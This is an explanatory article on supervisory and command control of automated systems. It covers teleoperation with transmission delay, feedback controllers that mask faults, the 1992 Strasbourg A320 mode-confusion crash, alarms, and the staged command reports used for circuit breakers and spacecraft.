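# Supervisory control and command control of autonomous systems

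## What supervisory control and command control are

An autonomous system is a machine or program that does its detailed work without a person operating it. Supervisory control and command control are two ways for a person to direct such a system while it runs. Central heating with a thermostat is a household example of supervisory control. The boiler switches itself on and off, and the people in the house occasionally check the thermostat and turn it up or down a degree. A dishwasher works by command control. Someone loads it, picks a programme and presses start. The machine then washes, rinses and drains on its own, beeps when it finishes, and does nothing more until someone gives it another command.

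In supervisory control, an automated process runs continuously while a human watches it and adjusts its targets. In command control, a human issues a command, and the machine executes it on its own, reports the result and waits for the next one. The report can be anything from a beep to a page of data from a spacecraft. The plainest difference is that work under command control has an end, as a wash cycle does. Work under supervisory control, such as keeping a house warm, is ongoing, so the boiler never finishes and needs a new command.

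Supervisory control and command control are both forms of direct control, the influence that humans have on a system while it operates. People also shape a machine's behaviour beforehand, through design and testing. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, treat this as a separate, indirect kind of control over weapons and driverless vehicles. Engineers who work on remote manipulators tend to use "direct control" more narrowly, for an operator moving the arm by hand, which is better called manual control.

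### Control loops and set points

In manual control, a person moves the actuators (the valves, motors or brakes that act on the world) and corrects the errors. Someone running a bath feels that the water is too cold, opens the hot tap a little and feels again. This cycle of measuring something, comparing it with a target and acting to reduce the difference is a control loop, and here it runs through the bather's hand and brain. Control can be manual even at a distance. Around 1945 Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, built mechanical linkages that let an operator handle radioactive material inside a sealed cell. The operator stood outside and moved the remote hand by moving their own.

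Automatic control takes the person out of the cycle. A thermostat measures the room temperature and compares it with the set point, the target value the controller is meant to hold. With a set point of 20 degrees and a reading of 18.5, the error is 1.5 degrees, and the boiler runs until the error is gone. If someone opens a window, the reading drops and the boiler runs for longer, though nobody has touched the controls. Engineers say such a controller "closes the loop", because the effect of its action comes back to it as a new measurement. A simple toaster runs open loop, because its timer cuts the heat after two minutes however brown the bread is.

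In debates about autonomous weapons, "loop" means something slightly different, the path from a decision to an action. A human is *in the loop* if the machine needs a human act to proceed, and *on the loop* if the machine proceeds unless a human stops it. In Firlej and Taeihagh's military version, a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, while a weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself but a person can override it. They add a third case, *out of the loop*, for weapons that act without any human input.

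Supervisory control puts the human on the loop, since the process continues even if the human does nothing. Under command control, the human is in the loop between commands, because no new task starts without an order. During a task, the human is on the loop only if there is a stop button and enough time to press it.

### The manipulator on the Moon

These ideas grew out of a practical problem in the 1960s. Engineers wanted to control a mechanical arm on the Moon from Earth, but a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel each way. An operator moving the arm by hand would see the result of each movement more than two and a half seconds after making it. If the gripper drifted to the left of a rock, it would have moved further by the time the picture on Earth showed the drift, and the correction would take another 1.3 seconds to arrive, so an operator who kept correcting what the screen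 showed would soon be correcting errors that no longer existed.

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell (1963), engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measured how a delay affects the time a person needs for a simple handling task. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a remote unit with its own computer, "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base". They proposed this because of the delay and because the operator could not directly observe the arm's surroundings.

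The proposal moves the fast control loop to the Moon, where a computer reads the arm's sensors and corrects the movement at once. Only the order to pick up the rock and a later report of whether it worked have to cross space. The operator still loses a few seconds on every order, but the delay is no longer inside the loop that guides the gripper, so it cannot disrupt the movement.

Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, recalls that Surveyor, an early American lunar craft, demonstrated the problem of delay on a real mission. He adds that supervisory control proved useful even without a delay, for instance when an arm is about to hit something or drop what it holds and must react faster than a distant operator can. The machine does not have to be far away either, so an idea first used to deal with delay in space became a general description of people working through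 computers.

By the 1980s, the standard description of supervisory control included two computers. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) describes a human-interactive computer that sits with the operator, interprets commands and answers questions. A task-interactive computer sits with the process and runs the control loop through its sensors and actuators. Distance, time or the limited capacity of a communication line typically separates the two. One human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones, which allows a single person to direct many machines.

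### A strict definition and a looser one

In February 1983, nine experts met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, to discuss how to study this kind of work. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) edited the outcome for the US National Research Council as *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. The text explains supervisory control by analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. The more intelligent the staff, the less the supervisor has to be involved.

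It then gives two definitions. In the strict sense, one or more people set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes its own control loop through sensors, effectors (its artificial hands) and the task environment. This sense is strict because the computer needs only a general authorisation from the supervisor to respond to what its sensors register, not approval for each response.

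In the looser sense, a computer only has to perform a complicated translation between the person and the process. It may condense large amounts of data into one display, or turn a short command into the many detailed actions needed to carry it out. Turning commands into actions qualifies even without immediate feedback, in which case the detailed execution is open loop.

Supervisory control in the set-point sense always meets the strict definition, because a set point is useless without a controller that measures and compares. Command control may meet the strict definition or only the looser one. A kettle and a toaster, for example, both take a command, carry it out, signal that they have finished, and wait. The kettle closes a loop of its own because it switches off when it senses boiling, whereas the toaster only runs down its timer. Devices this simple are fair examples, since Sheridan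 and Hennessy count the relay circuit of a lift as the computer in their simplest case. Factory robots differ in the same way. One robot may move its gripper through a stored series of positions whether or not there is a part to pick up, while another closes its gripper until a force sensor registers contact.

The operator cannot always tell the difference. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor always sees and acts through the computer, and so may not know whether its detailed behaviour is open loop or closed loop. A dishwasher, for example, makes the same beep whether the plates are clean or dirty.

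### One name for both forms

The standard literature uses "supervisory control" for both forms, although the case that gave rise to the term, the arm on the Moon, looks more like the dishwasher than the boiler. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish, an early student of the subject, wanted to model how a human "commands and controls" a system whose automatic subroutines can take over portions of a task. The definition in Inagaki (2018), *監視制御とは* ("What supervisory control is"), still centres on the command form. In this definition, a person decides what to do and instructs the computer, the computer controls accordingly, and the person monitors whether it does so properly. Sheridan and Hennessy apply the term both to continuous processes, such as oil refining and power generation, and to robots and other machines that do one discrete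 task after another.

"Command control", by contrast, is a convenient label for a form that has no established name. The narrower vocabulary is useful because the two forms require different things of the human. From here on, "supervisory control" means the set-point form, and "supervisory control in the broad sense" refers to Sheridan's umbrella term.

Both forms differ from military command and control, which is the authority, staff, communications and procedures by which commanders direct their forces. They also differ from supervisory control in the Ramadge-Wonham theory of discrete-event systems, where the "supervisor" is a formally derived controller rather than a person. This controller keeps a machine within a specification by blocking certain events, but it cannot force an event to happen.

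### The five roles of the human

Sheridan divides the human's work into five roles: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Sheridan and Hennessy, who say "instruct" for "teach", describe them as follows. Planning is deciding what the computer should control automatically and when to shut it down. Teaching is programming those plans into the computer. Monitoring is checking whether the automatic operation is satisfactory and adjusting set points while it continues. Intervening is breaking into the automatic loop to switch tasks, deal with an emergency by hand or make repairs. For example, a lift operator intervenes by pressing the "door open" button when a passenger is coming. Learning is using experience to plan better next time.

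The person repeats these roles at different intervals. They alternate between monitoring and making small adjustments with little or no delay. Less often, they intervene and then return to teaching. They use what they have learned to make new plans even less often.

Sheridan and Hennessy's descriptions suggest which human roles matter most in each form of control, although they do not weigh the roles separately for the two forms. They put set-point adjustment under monitoring, in the fastest cycle, and tie planning mainly to starting and stopping. A refinery or a heating system seldom starts or stops, so in supervisory control monitoring takes up most of the human's time. Intervention is rare, but a great deal may depend on it. In command control, every task needs its own plan and instruction, so planning and teaching matter most, and monitoring may involve only reading reports.

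Giving a robot a new task can be either intervention or teaching. It is intervention if it stops an automatic process that would otherwise have continued, and ordinary teaching if the robot has already finished its last task.

The list does not always have five items, either. Sheridan's March 1984 report includes a separate item between monitoring and intervening, which is discovering when the machine fails or completes its task. *Automation*, a short later essay by Sheridan, puts diagnosing problems there instead. The 1984 wording is more useful here because failure and completion affect the two forms of control differently. A continuous process can fail but has no completion, so the operator has to find the failure in the readings while everything else continues. A command can end in failure or completion, and the operator depends on the machine's report to learn which.

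### Why the ten-level scale does not separate them

The best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels from complete human control to complete computer control, comes from the same line of research. Its source is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. In a revised wording reproduced by PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, the human at level 1 does the whole task except for the machine's actual operation, and at level 2 the human asks the computer to suggest options.

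The scale ranks how much of the choosing a person leaves to the computer. A later version, reproduced in *Automation in Aviation* by the American research organisation MITRE, is titled levels of automation "of Decision and Action Selection". The scale does not cover what happens after the choice. An operator who picks a new set point from a list the computer suggests is at the same level as one who picks a command from a similar list, although the process runs on indefinitely in the first case and the machine finishes and waits in the second. A system can also change level while the form of control stays the same. A thermostat that begins to suggest its own set points moves up the scale, but the household still directs it by supervisory control. Sheridan (2011) set out to sharpen the distinctions between these concepts in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory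 Control, and Adaptive Control*.

Giving a whole machine a single level can also mislead, because its functions may differ. Firlej and Taeihagh compare the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun with precision-guided munitions. The sentry gun targets autonomously, using motion detectors, but its movement, navigation and trigger are not autonomous. The munitions move and trigger themselves, but people choose the target. Similarly, one machine can use supervisory control for some functions and command control for others. In many cars, the cruise control holds a speed that the driver adjusts, while the parking assistant takes an order, steers into the space and stops.

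## How a human controls a process by its set points

A tank of oil with an electric heater can show how supervisory control works and most of the ways it fails. A controller keeps the oil's temperature at its set point, as a thermostat does for a room, and the supervisor intervenes only occasionally.

### Once round the loop

Engineers write r for the set point, x for the measured value and e = r − x for the error. Suppose the oil should be 60 degrees warmer than the room and the sensor reads 58. The error is 2 degrees, which the controller converts into a heater power u between 0 and 100 per cent. The heater (the actuator) warms the oil (the process), the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

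How warm the oil gets depends on the power and on how much heat escapes. If nobody touches the power, the tank in this example settles at

x = Ku − d

where x is in degrees above room temperature, K is the number of degrees that each per cent of power is worth, and d is any extra loss of heat, for instance through damaged insulation, expressed in degrees. With K = 1 and no extra loss, 60 per cent power keeps the oil at 60 degrees.

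The simplest correction is proportional action, which changes the power in proportion to the error. A controller might start from the usual 60 per cent and add 4 per cent for every degree that the oil is too cold:

u = 60 + 4e

This reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose damp insulation causes an extra loss of 10 degrees. With the power fixed at 60 per cent, the oil would cool to 50 degrees. With the controller it settles at 58, because an error of 2 degrees raises the power by 8 points to 68 per cent, and 68 − 10 = 58. It cannot get back to 60, because at 60 the error would be zero, the extra power would disappear and the oil would cool again.

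People used to fix this by hand. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, explain that engineers added an adjustable bias to the proportional controller, under the name "reset", to get rid of the leftover error. In the tank, an operator would turn the bias up from 60 to 70. Engineers then automated the adjustment, and the automatic version is integral action. It adds up the error over time and keeps changing the power until the error is gone:

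u = 60 + 4e + 10∫e dt

With time measured in hours, the integral term adds another 10 per cent of power for every hour the oil stays one degree too cold. A controller that combines proportional and integral terms is a PI controller, and a PID controller adds a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Integral action saves the operator from adjusting the bias by hand, but an operator who had to turn it up every few hours knew that the tank was losing heat.

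### What the supervisor can change

The supervisor most often intervenes by changing the set point. Raising it from 60 to 70 immediately creates a 10-degree error, so the proportional term alone adds another 40 per cent and the heater goes to full power. Operators who want a gentler change move the set point in small steps.

They can also change limits, which restrict what the controller may do or what anyone may ask of it. A supervisor might cap the heater at 80 per cent to make it last longer, or block set points above 90 degrees. With the cap, the heater can no longer keep the oil at 60 degrees once the extra loss passes 20 degrees.

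The operating mode determines which quantity the controller holds. In a heated tank, for example, one mode might hold the temperature and another the heater power. An entry of "60" is valid in both modes, and when the tank is working normally, both bring it to 60 degrees, because 60 per cent power produces that temperature. If extra heat loss lowers the temperature by 10 degrees at a given power, the temperature mode still keeps the tank at 60 degrees, but the power mode leaves it at 50.

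The controller gains are the 4 and the 10 in the formula above. Higher gains correct errors faster, but very high gains make the temperature oscillate. Oil takes time to warm, so the controller keeps adding heat before the sensor detects the heat already added. The temperature overshoots, and the controller then cuts the power too far. In one tuning method from the 1940s, an engineer raises the gain until oscillation begins and then lowers it. Engineers, rather than the operator on shift, usually change the gains.

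Finally, the supervisor can switch to manual. This opens the loop, and the heater stays at whatever power the supervisor sets. A well-designed controller keeps adjusting its own output to match the manual setting, so that the heater's power does not jump when the supervisor switches back to automatic.

### Set points above set points

A large plant has far more loops than one person could set, so engineers have some loops set others. If steam heats the tank instead of electricity, the temperature controller can calculate how much steam the tank needs and pass that figure as the set point to a second controller, which measures the steam flow and moves the valve. Engineers call this cascade control. When the steam pressure drops, the flow controller opens the valve further within seconds, before the oil has time to cool.

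There may be another layer above the temperature controller, such as a program that calculates the right temperature for each product. The operator works at the top, through control-room screens, and may type a single number that changes the targets of several controllers below. This saves a lot of work, but an error in that number affects all of those controllers.

Each layer also has its own mode. Suppose a technician sets the flow controller to a fixed local target during maintenance and forgets to switch it back. The temperature controller still calculates a steam flow, but nothing acts on it. If an operator raises the temperature set point, the screen will show the new number, but the oil temperature will not change in response.

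Operators can follow a process more easily if displays show targets next to readings. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the work that automation leaves to people, notes that this is simple when the acceptable range is fixed. It is harder in batch processes, where the correct value changes during the run and the operator has to know, for example, what the temperature should be at a given minute.

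### How a good controller hides a fault

Suppose the insulation on the heated tank slowly fails, so that d rises by 1 degree an hour, while the set point stays at 60. The PI controller raises the power by 1 per cent an hour to make up for the loss. An error of a tenth of a degree is enough to produce this increase, so the display stays at 59.9. The heater reaches 80 per cent after 20 hours and 100 per cent after about 40. The power can then rise no further, so the temperature begins to fall by a degree an hour.

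For 40 hours, anyone who watched only the temperature would have thought the tank was healthy. Under worse control, the temperature would have fallen sooner, and they would have noticed the problem earlier. The table shows what happens under three kinds of control if the operator reacts when the oil has cooled to 55 degrees.

| Control | Oil reaches 55 degrees after | Heater power by then | Power still in reserve |
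|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed power of 60 per cent | 5 hours | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Proportional action only | 25 hours | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Proportional and integral action | 45 hours | 100 per cent | None |

The better a controller holds a process at its set point, the later the operator learns of a fault and the less room they have to respond. Bainbridge describes this effect in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting it until the trend is beyond control. The 2013 paper *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* makes the same point about feedback in general, which weakens the effect of a fault and so makes the fault harder to detect.

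A supervisor therefore needs to see the controller's effort as well as its result. In the tank, effort is the heater power, and the remaining margin is the distance to 100 per cent. At hour 20 the temperature shows no sign of trouble, but a chart of the power shows that it has climbed steadily from 60 to 80 per cent. At that rate, the heater will reach full power in about 20 hours. In the steam-heated version, the operator has to check the valve position, because the temperature and steam flow could both be right even though the controller had already opened the valve almost fully to compensate for a failing steam supply.

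The heater works harder when something is broken, but also when someone pumps in cold oil. To tell these apart, fault detection software uses a model of the healthy process to predict the measurement at the current level of effort. At hour 20 the model predicts 80 degrees from 80 per cent power, but the sensor reads 60. The difference of 20, which engineers call a residual, is exactly the extra heat loss. In one test in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, each of three detectors responded to only one of three faults, so the residuals also showed which fault had occurred. The method depends on a good model. If the model omitted deliveries of cold oil, the software would raise an alarm at every delivery.

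Integral action causes a further problem, called integral windup, once the heater reaches its limit. The error persists, so the integral term keeps growing although the heater cannot respond. The same thing can happen with cruise control on a steep hill. The throttle is fully open but the car is still too slow, so the controller keeps accumulating error. When the car regains its set speed, the throttle stays open until the accumulated error has run down, and the car overshoots. Designers prevent windup by feeding the gap between the commanded and the achievable throttle back into the controller. The gap would be worth showing to the supervisor too, because the feedback loop is broken while it lasts.

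### When the set point is met and the purpose is not

A controller can hold its set point perfectly and still produce the wrong result. If the sensor reads 5 degrees too high, the controller holds the oil at 55 degrees while the display shows 60. The drop in heater power to 55 per cent is a clue, but power would also drop if the tank were losing less heat than usual. The operator can only tell which has happened by checking a second thermometer.

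The sensor may also be accurate but in the wrong place, like a thermostat in a warm hallway that keeps the hall at 20 degrees while the bedrooms stay cold. Or the measured quantity may no longer indicate what people care about. If the plant heats the oil to 60 degrees to make it thin enough to pump, and a supplier delivers a thicker grade, 60 is no longer the right target. The control loop can't detect this, so the supervisor has to know why the set point is 60 and check the pump.

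If an operator means to set the oil temperature to 60 but types 66, the controller heats the oil to 66. A limit on entries would stop 600 but not 66, because 66 is a reasonable temperature at other times. A correct value entered in the wrong mode is even harder to spot, because an operator who checks the number sees the one they meant to enter.

### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the findings of the commission that investigated the crash.

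The A320's autopilot could control a descent in two modes. The pilot set a rate in feet per minute in vertical-speed mode and an angle in degrees in flight-path-angle mode. Both modes used the same knob and display window. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, the window showed "-3.3" for a descent of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

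The captain had announced a descent angle of 3.3 degrees in his briefing, which corresponds to about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. It hit the mountain at 2,620 feet. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives 4,300 feet as the correct altitude at that point. The commission found that the flight controls had moved exactly as they would under a normal autopilot with a set point of 3,300 feet per minute.

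The design may explain how the error happened. The A320 paired heading with vertical speed and track with flight path angle, and one button switched between the pairs. Air traffic control was giving the crew headings to fly, and the commission thought the captain might have put off switching to track and flight path angle because heading mode made those instructions easier to follow. He could then set a number and start the descent with one continuous movement of a single knob. The mode button was some distance away, and the descent would begin whether or not he had pressed it.

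The window showed the active mode in letters about a third the size of the digits. The commission judged that a pilot who had confused 33 with 3.3 would hardly notice the mistake from the displayed value alone.

The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's report states that the investigators could not establish any scenario with certainty. They rated two explanations "quite probable". In one, the crew entered the right value for angle mode, believing the autopilot was in that mode when it was in vertical-speed mode. In the other, the captain knew it was in vertical-speed mode but mechanically entered the number from his briefing, which was wrong for that mode. The flight data would look the same in both cases. The FAA's account at one point calls the mode error "highly probable", which is stronger than the investigators' wording.

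The commission considered a malfunction "not very probable" but could not exclude it. Eight months after the crash, a faulty memory chip in the control panel of another Air Inter A320 corrupted the descent value the pilot selected. Investigators knew of only one panel with this fault in 1.4 million flying hours.

The investigators could not demonstrate that the layout had caused the crash, but they concluded that it could have contributed to "the creation of the accident situation", as quoted in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. Later displays show all four digits of a vertical speed, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300". This makes the two modes much harder to confuse if the pilot looks at the window.

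In all the explanations, nobody noticed the steep descent, which began just under a minute before impact. For about the last 40 seconds, the needle of the vertical speed indicator was amber and at the end of its scale. The captain noticed 28 seconds before impact that the aircraft was flying too fast, and he extended the airbrakes without asking why the speed was rising. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, which they were having trouble doing.

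### How often to look

No supervisor can watch everything all the time. The Strasbourg commission observed that anyone who operates an automatic system has to assume it will behave as expected between checks. Otherwise they would have to check it infinitely often.

*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for calculating how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process. At each look, the supervisor resets the controls according to the best information available. Looking too often takes attention that could go elsewhere, and waiting too long leaves the controls set for conditions that have changed. The procedure finds the wait with the highest expected payoff.

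Bayesian preposterior analysis estimates the value of an observation before anyone makes it. The supervisor assigns a probability to each possible reading and works out the best adjustment and its payoff in each case. The average of these payoffs, weighted by probability, is the expected value of looking at that moment. Repeating the calculation for different waiting times shows which one is best.

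A simplified case with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the ideal set point drifts at random, and the average squared difference between the ideal and the actual set point grows by 1 for every hour since the last check. Each check costs as much as two hours spent at a squared difference of 1. If the supervisor checks every T hours, the average cost per hour is

2/T + T/2

The first term is the penalty for checking and the second is the penalty for having out-of-date information. The total is 2.5 when checking every hour, 2 every two hours, and 2.5 every four hours, so the best interval is two hours. If the penalty for each check were four times as large, the best interval would double. If the squared difference grew four times as fast, the interval would halve.

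People do not follow the optimum very closely. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly varying signal under the same kind of cost, a charge for sampling plus the mean squared error. Their behaviour fell short of the best strategy in several consistent ways. Sheridan's procedure is therefore better for advising people how often to look than for predicting how often they will.

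The advice also depends on what the supervisor looks at. Someone who reads the leaking tank's temperature every two hours will see the same normal reading 20 times before the heater reaches full power. Checking the heater power once on the second day would reveal the problem, while reading the temperature even every ten minutes would not.

### What alarms and hard limits add

A person who checks a process every two hours can take up to two hours to notice a sudden fault, even if that interval is sensible. Bainbridge argues that if people must notice a rare event quickly, they need artificial help, "even alarms on alarms". In a plant with many loops, an alarm also shows the operator where to look.

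How early an alarm sounds depends on which variable it monitors. In the tank, an alarm set at 55 degrees sounds after 45 hours, when the heater has already been at full power for five hours. An alarm set at 80 per cent heater power sounds after 20 hours, which is 20 hours before the temperature starts to fall. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system should also monitor its variables for unusual movements, and that it should fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully. Graceful degradation kept the tank's display at 59.9 degrees.

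Setting an alarm to sound earlier usually produces more false alarms. The heater-power alarm would sound whenever a large delivery of cold oil arrived, and operators who have repeatedly cancelled it for that reason may also cancel it when there is a real fault. Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. She also asks who will notice when the alarm system itself stops working.

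The aircraft in the Strasbourg crash had no ground proximity warning system, partly because of false alarms in earlier trials. Such a system uses a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground, and sounds an alert when a collision threatens. It works whether or not the crew has chosen the right mode and value, so it can catch an error in either, as well as a malfunction. Air Inter took part in trials of early versions in the 1970s, and its crews got many inappropriate warnings. French rules did not require the system, and the airline decided against it. By the time of the crash, Air Inter had begun to buy equipment for its A320s but had not installed any.

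The United States had made a different choice. According to the FAA, American aircraft under the control of their crews had flown into terrain an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975. After airlines began fitting the ground proximity warning system, the number dropped to zero in 1975 and did not exceed two in any year up to 1989. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in aviation may explain part of the drop. Pilots' reports also suggest that the system helped. Of 64 ground proximity alerts in a confidential American reporting scheme between 1983 and 1991, crews said that at least 35 had prevented an accident. The early false alarms were a defect, which manufacturers reduced in later versions, but crews without the system had one fewer chance to discover a mistake.

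Unlike an alarm, a hard limit acts without waiting for a person. A cut-out might switch off the tank's heater at 90 degrees regardless of the controller's output. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when stopping the process is simple and inexpensive. If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. Some failures, for example in a pressurised water reactor, develop within seconds and need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, nobody should build the process. An aircraft in flight is a harder case because any automatic response has to keep it flying.

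Hard limits, too, protect only against what they measure. To prevent excessive speed, the A320's autopilot would have abandoned the selected descent rate if the aircraft had reached 204 knots with its flaps in that position, but the aircraft hit the mountain at 190 knots. The tank's cut-out would not help with failing insulation either, because the oil never gets too hot.

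## How a human controls a machine by commands and reports

A person who directs a machine by commands has to find out what happened after each command before deciding on the next. Command control therefore depends on messages in both directions, and a lost or misleading message can cause trouble even when the machine works perfectly.

### One cycle, from order to report

A circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt the current in a power line. Suppose a control-room operator wants to switch off a line so that a crew can repair it, but the line's breaker is in a substation 50 kilometres away.

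The operator first composes a command. "Open breaker 12" is short because a breaker can only open or close. A robot arm can do far more, so its operator needs a richer language, which can be harder to use. McCandlish quotes the Soviet computer scientist Yershov, who thought that the closer a machine's input language comes to ordinary speech, the harder people have to work to fit their wording to what the machine can handle.

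The operator then checks the order while they can still cancel it. In many control rooms, the operator selects a breaker and then confirms the operation in a separate step. Between the two steps, the substation equipment sends back the identity of the selected breaker, so an operator who clicked on breaker 13 by mistake has a chance to notice.

The substation computer accepts or refuses the operator's order. It might refuse because the message arrived damaged, because a technician has switched the breaker to local control, or because the gas that puts out the electric arc inside the breaker has leaked. The operator learns from a refusal that nothing has moved, and often why.

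If the computer accepts the order, it sends current through a coil to release a latch. A spring then pulls the contacts apart in less than a tenth of a second. The computer reports that the breaker is open, and the operator checks this against a separate measurement of the current in the line, which should have dropped to zero. The breaker stays open until someone orders it to close.

The whole cycle takes a few seconds for a breaker but can take a day for a Mars rover, because the rover's controllers usually send a day's worth of commands at a time.

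### What each report establishes

If the screen shows "OK" after an order, the message could stand for any of five different reports, each of which leaves something unknown. The operator needs to know which report it is.

| Report | What it establishes for the breaker | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Received | An undamaged message has reached the substation | The computer may refuse the order |
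| Accepted | The breaker is under remote control and ready to open | The coil may have burnt out |
| Started | Current is flowing through the coil | The latch may be stuck |
| Finished | A small contact on the mechanism has moved to "open" | A broken linkage may have left one of the main contacts closed |
| Effect confirmed | Separate instruments show no current in the line | The line may still be live from its other end |

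The last report confirms only that the breaker has interrupted the current, as ordered. The line may still have voltage and be unsafe to touch, so the crew tests for voltage and connects the line to earth before starting work.

Spacecraft engineers have built these distinctions into their telecommands, the orders they send by radio. Under the European standard for telecommand packets, a spacecraft can send separate reports when it accepts a command, starts it, makes progress with it and completes it. Controllers request the reports they want by setting four markers in each command, one for each stage. The spacecraft reports failures even if no one has requested a report. The radio link separately acknowledges that a message has arrived, and controllers can check a command's effect in the measurements the spacecraft routinely sends. After ordering a heater to switch on, for example, they would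 expect the current to rise at once and the temperature to rise some minutes later.

Reporting in stages helps to locate a fault. If the spacecraft received a command but rejected it, the controllers probably wrote it incorrectly or sent it while the spacecraft was in the wrong mode. If the spacecraft completed the command but the heater is still cold, they should check the heater or its wiring. Controllers also work out when each report is due, because a missing report is otherwise easy to overlook.

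The reports do not have to be elaborate. McCandlish had people move a simulated block on a screen and showed them the scene for only 0.6 seconds in every 4.2. The glimpses were moving pictures in some runs and stills in others. An experienced participant took 127 seconds on average with moving glimpses and 128 with stills. A beginner took 140 seconds with moving glimpses and 176 with stills, but he did all the runs with stills first, so practice may explain part of the difference. McCandlish concluded that a low-capacity channel might be enough for remote manipulation, or that several operators could share one channel.

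### Moving and waiting

The problem of controlling an arm on the Moon led engineers to study how delay affects people who control a machine by hand. After a first experiment with Sheridan, Ferrell tested simple and complex tasks in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965) and found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, waited for the delayed picture to show the result, and then made the next movement.

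Operators who stop between movements avoid correcting errors that no longer exist, but people do not always begin this way. McCandlish's participants first tried to steer the block continuously, and gave this up after some runs with a noticeable delay. When a visitor with no practice tried to manoeuvre a heavy, slow-responding block with a delay of 3.2 seconds, the movement became unstable.

Moving and waiting makes the time for a task predictable. According to Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Ferrell could predict it from the length of the delay, the time the task took without delay, and the number of separate movements it needed. Black found that each wait added slightly more than the delay itself. As a formula, this gives

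T = T₀ + N(D + r)

where T is the time with delay, T₀ the time without it, N the number of waits, D the delay for the round trip, and r the moment the operator needs to react to the returning picture.

Suppose a task takes 10 seconds without delay, and with a 3-second delay the operator has to stop and wait 8 times. If the operator reacts instantly, the task takes 10 + 8 × 3 = 34 seconds. If the operator takes 0.2 seconds to react after each wait, it takes 35.6 seconds, most of which is spent waiting.

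More precise work requires more waits. Ferrell measured difficulty as the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to be covered to the permitted final error, and the number of waits rose in proportion to it. Each halving of the permitted error therefore adds about the same number of waits, so going from 2 centimetres to 1 adds about as much time as going from 1 centimetre to half a centimetre.

Ferrell had used a simple manipulator that could move in two directions and grasp. Black wanted to know whether Ferrell's conclusions also applied to an arm that moves and turns as freely as a human one. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate with a hole over a peg. Each task had an easy and a precise version. The students watched through a television camera, and in half of the 360 trials Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. He ran one videotape through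 two recorders placed 26 inches apart, so the second played back what the first had just recorded.

All three students moved and waited, although nobody had told them to. The average completion time rose linearly with the average number of waits, as Ferrell had found. Tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. Black calls the factor of ten a coincidence, since a different delay would have produced a different factor.

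The delay hurt precise work most. With the delay, the students spent a larger share of the total time positioning an object and a smaller share carrying it. When they fitted the plate over the peg, the smaller hole was significantly harder with the delay, but the size of the hole made little difference without it. Because the television picture gave little sense of depth, the students had also learned to move an object quickly back and forth until it looked right, which was impossible when each look took 3.5 seconds.

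Waiting caused errors because the arm copied the operator's hand, and a hand drifts when a person tries to hold it still for 3.5 seconds, if only because the person breathes. Black recommended a brake to hold the arm in place between movements. Operators also sometimes pressed the gripper against the table without feeling it, and took several cycles of moving and waiting to discover why the arm would not move sideways.

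Later work has found a similar pattern. In *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time*, Hoffmann and Drury (2019) discuss an experiment by Scholcover and Gillan in which the time for a complex tracking task with a simple remote robot grew linearly with the delay. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, which concerns remote surgery, reports that people start to move and pause at a delay of about 1.5 seconds. The pauses preserved their accuracy but made the task take longer. When the experimenters imposed a pace, accuracy fell substantially at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some participants could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed. Moving and pausing therefore works only if the task can be safely interrupted, as when moving a block but not when treating a bleeding vessel, which gets worse during every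 pause.

### Paying for the delay once

Command control removes most of the waits. If the machine in the worked example can do the whole task on a single order, and works as fast as a person would without delay, the operator has the result after 10 + 3 = 13 seconds instead of 34. Even a slower machine would beat control by hand, as long as it took less than 31 seconds to do the work.

The advantage of sending a single command grows with the delay. If a signal's round trip takes 20 minutes, as it can between Earth and Mars, waiting for 8 round trips adds 2 hours and 40 minutes to the task, while a single command adds 20 minutes.

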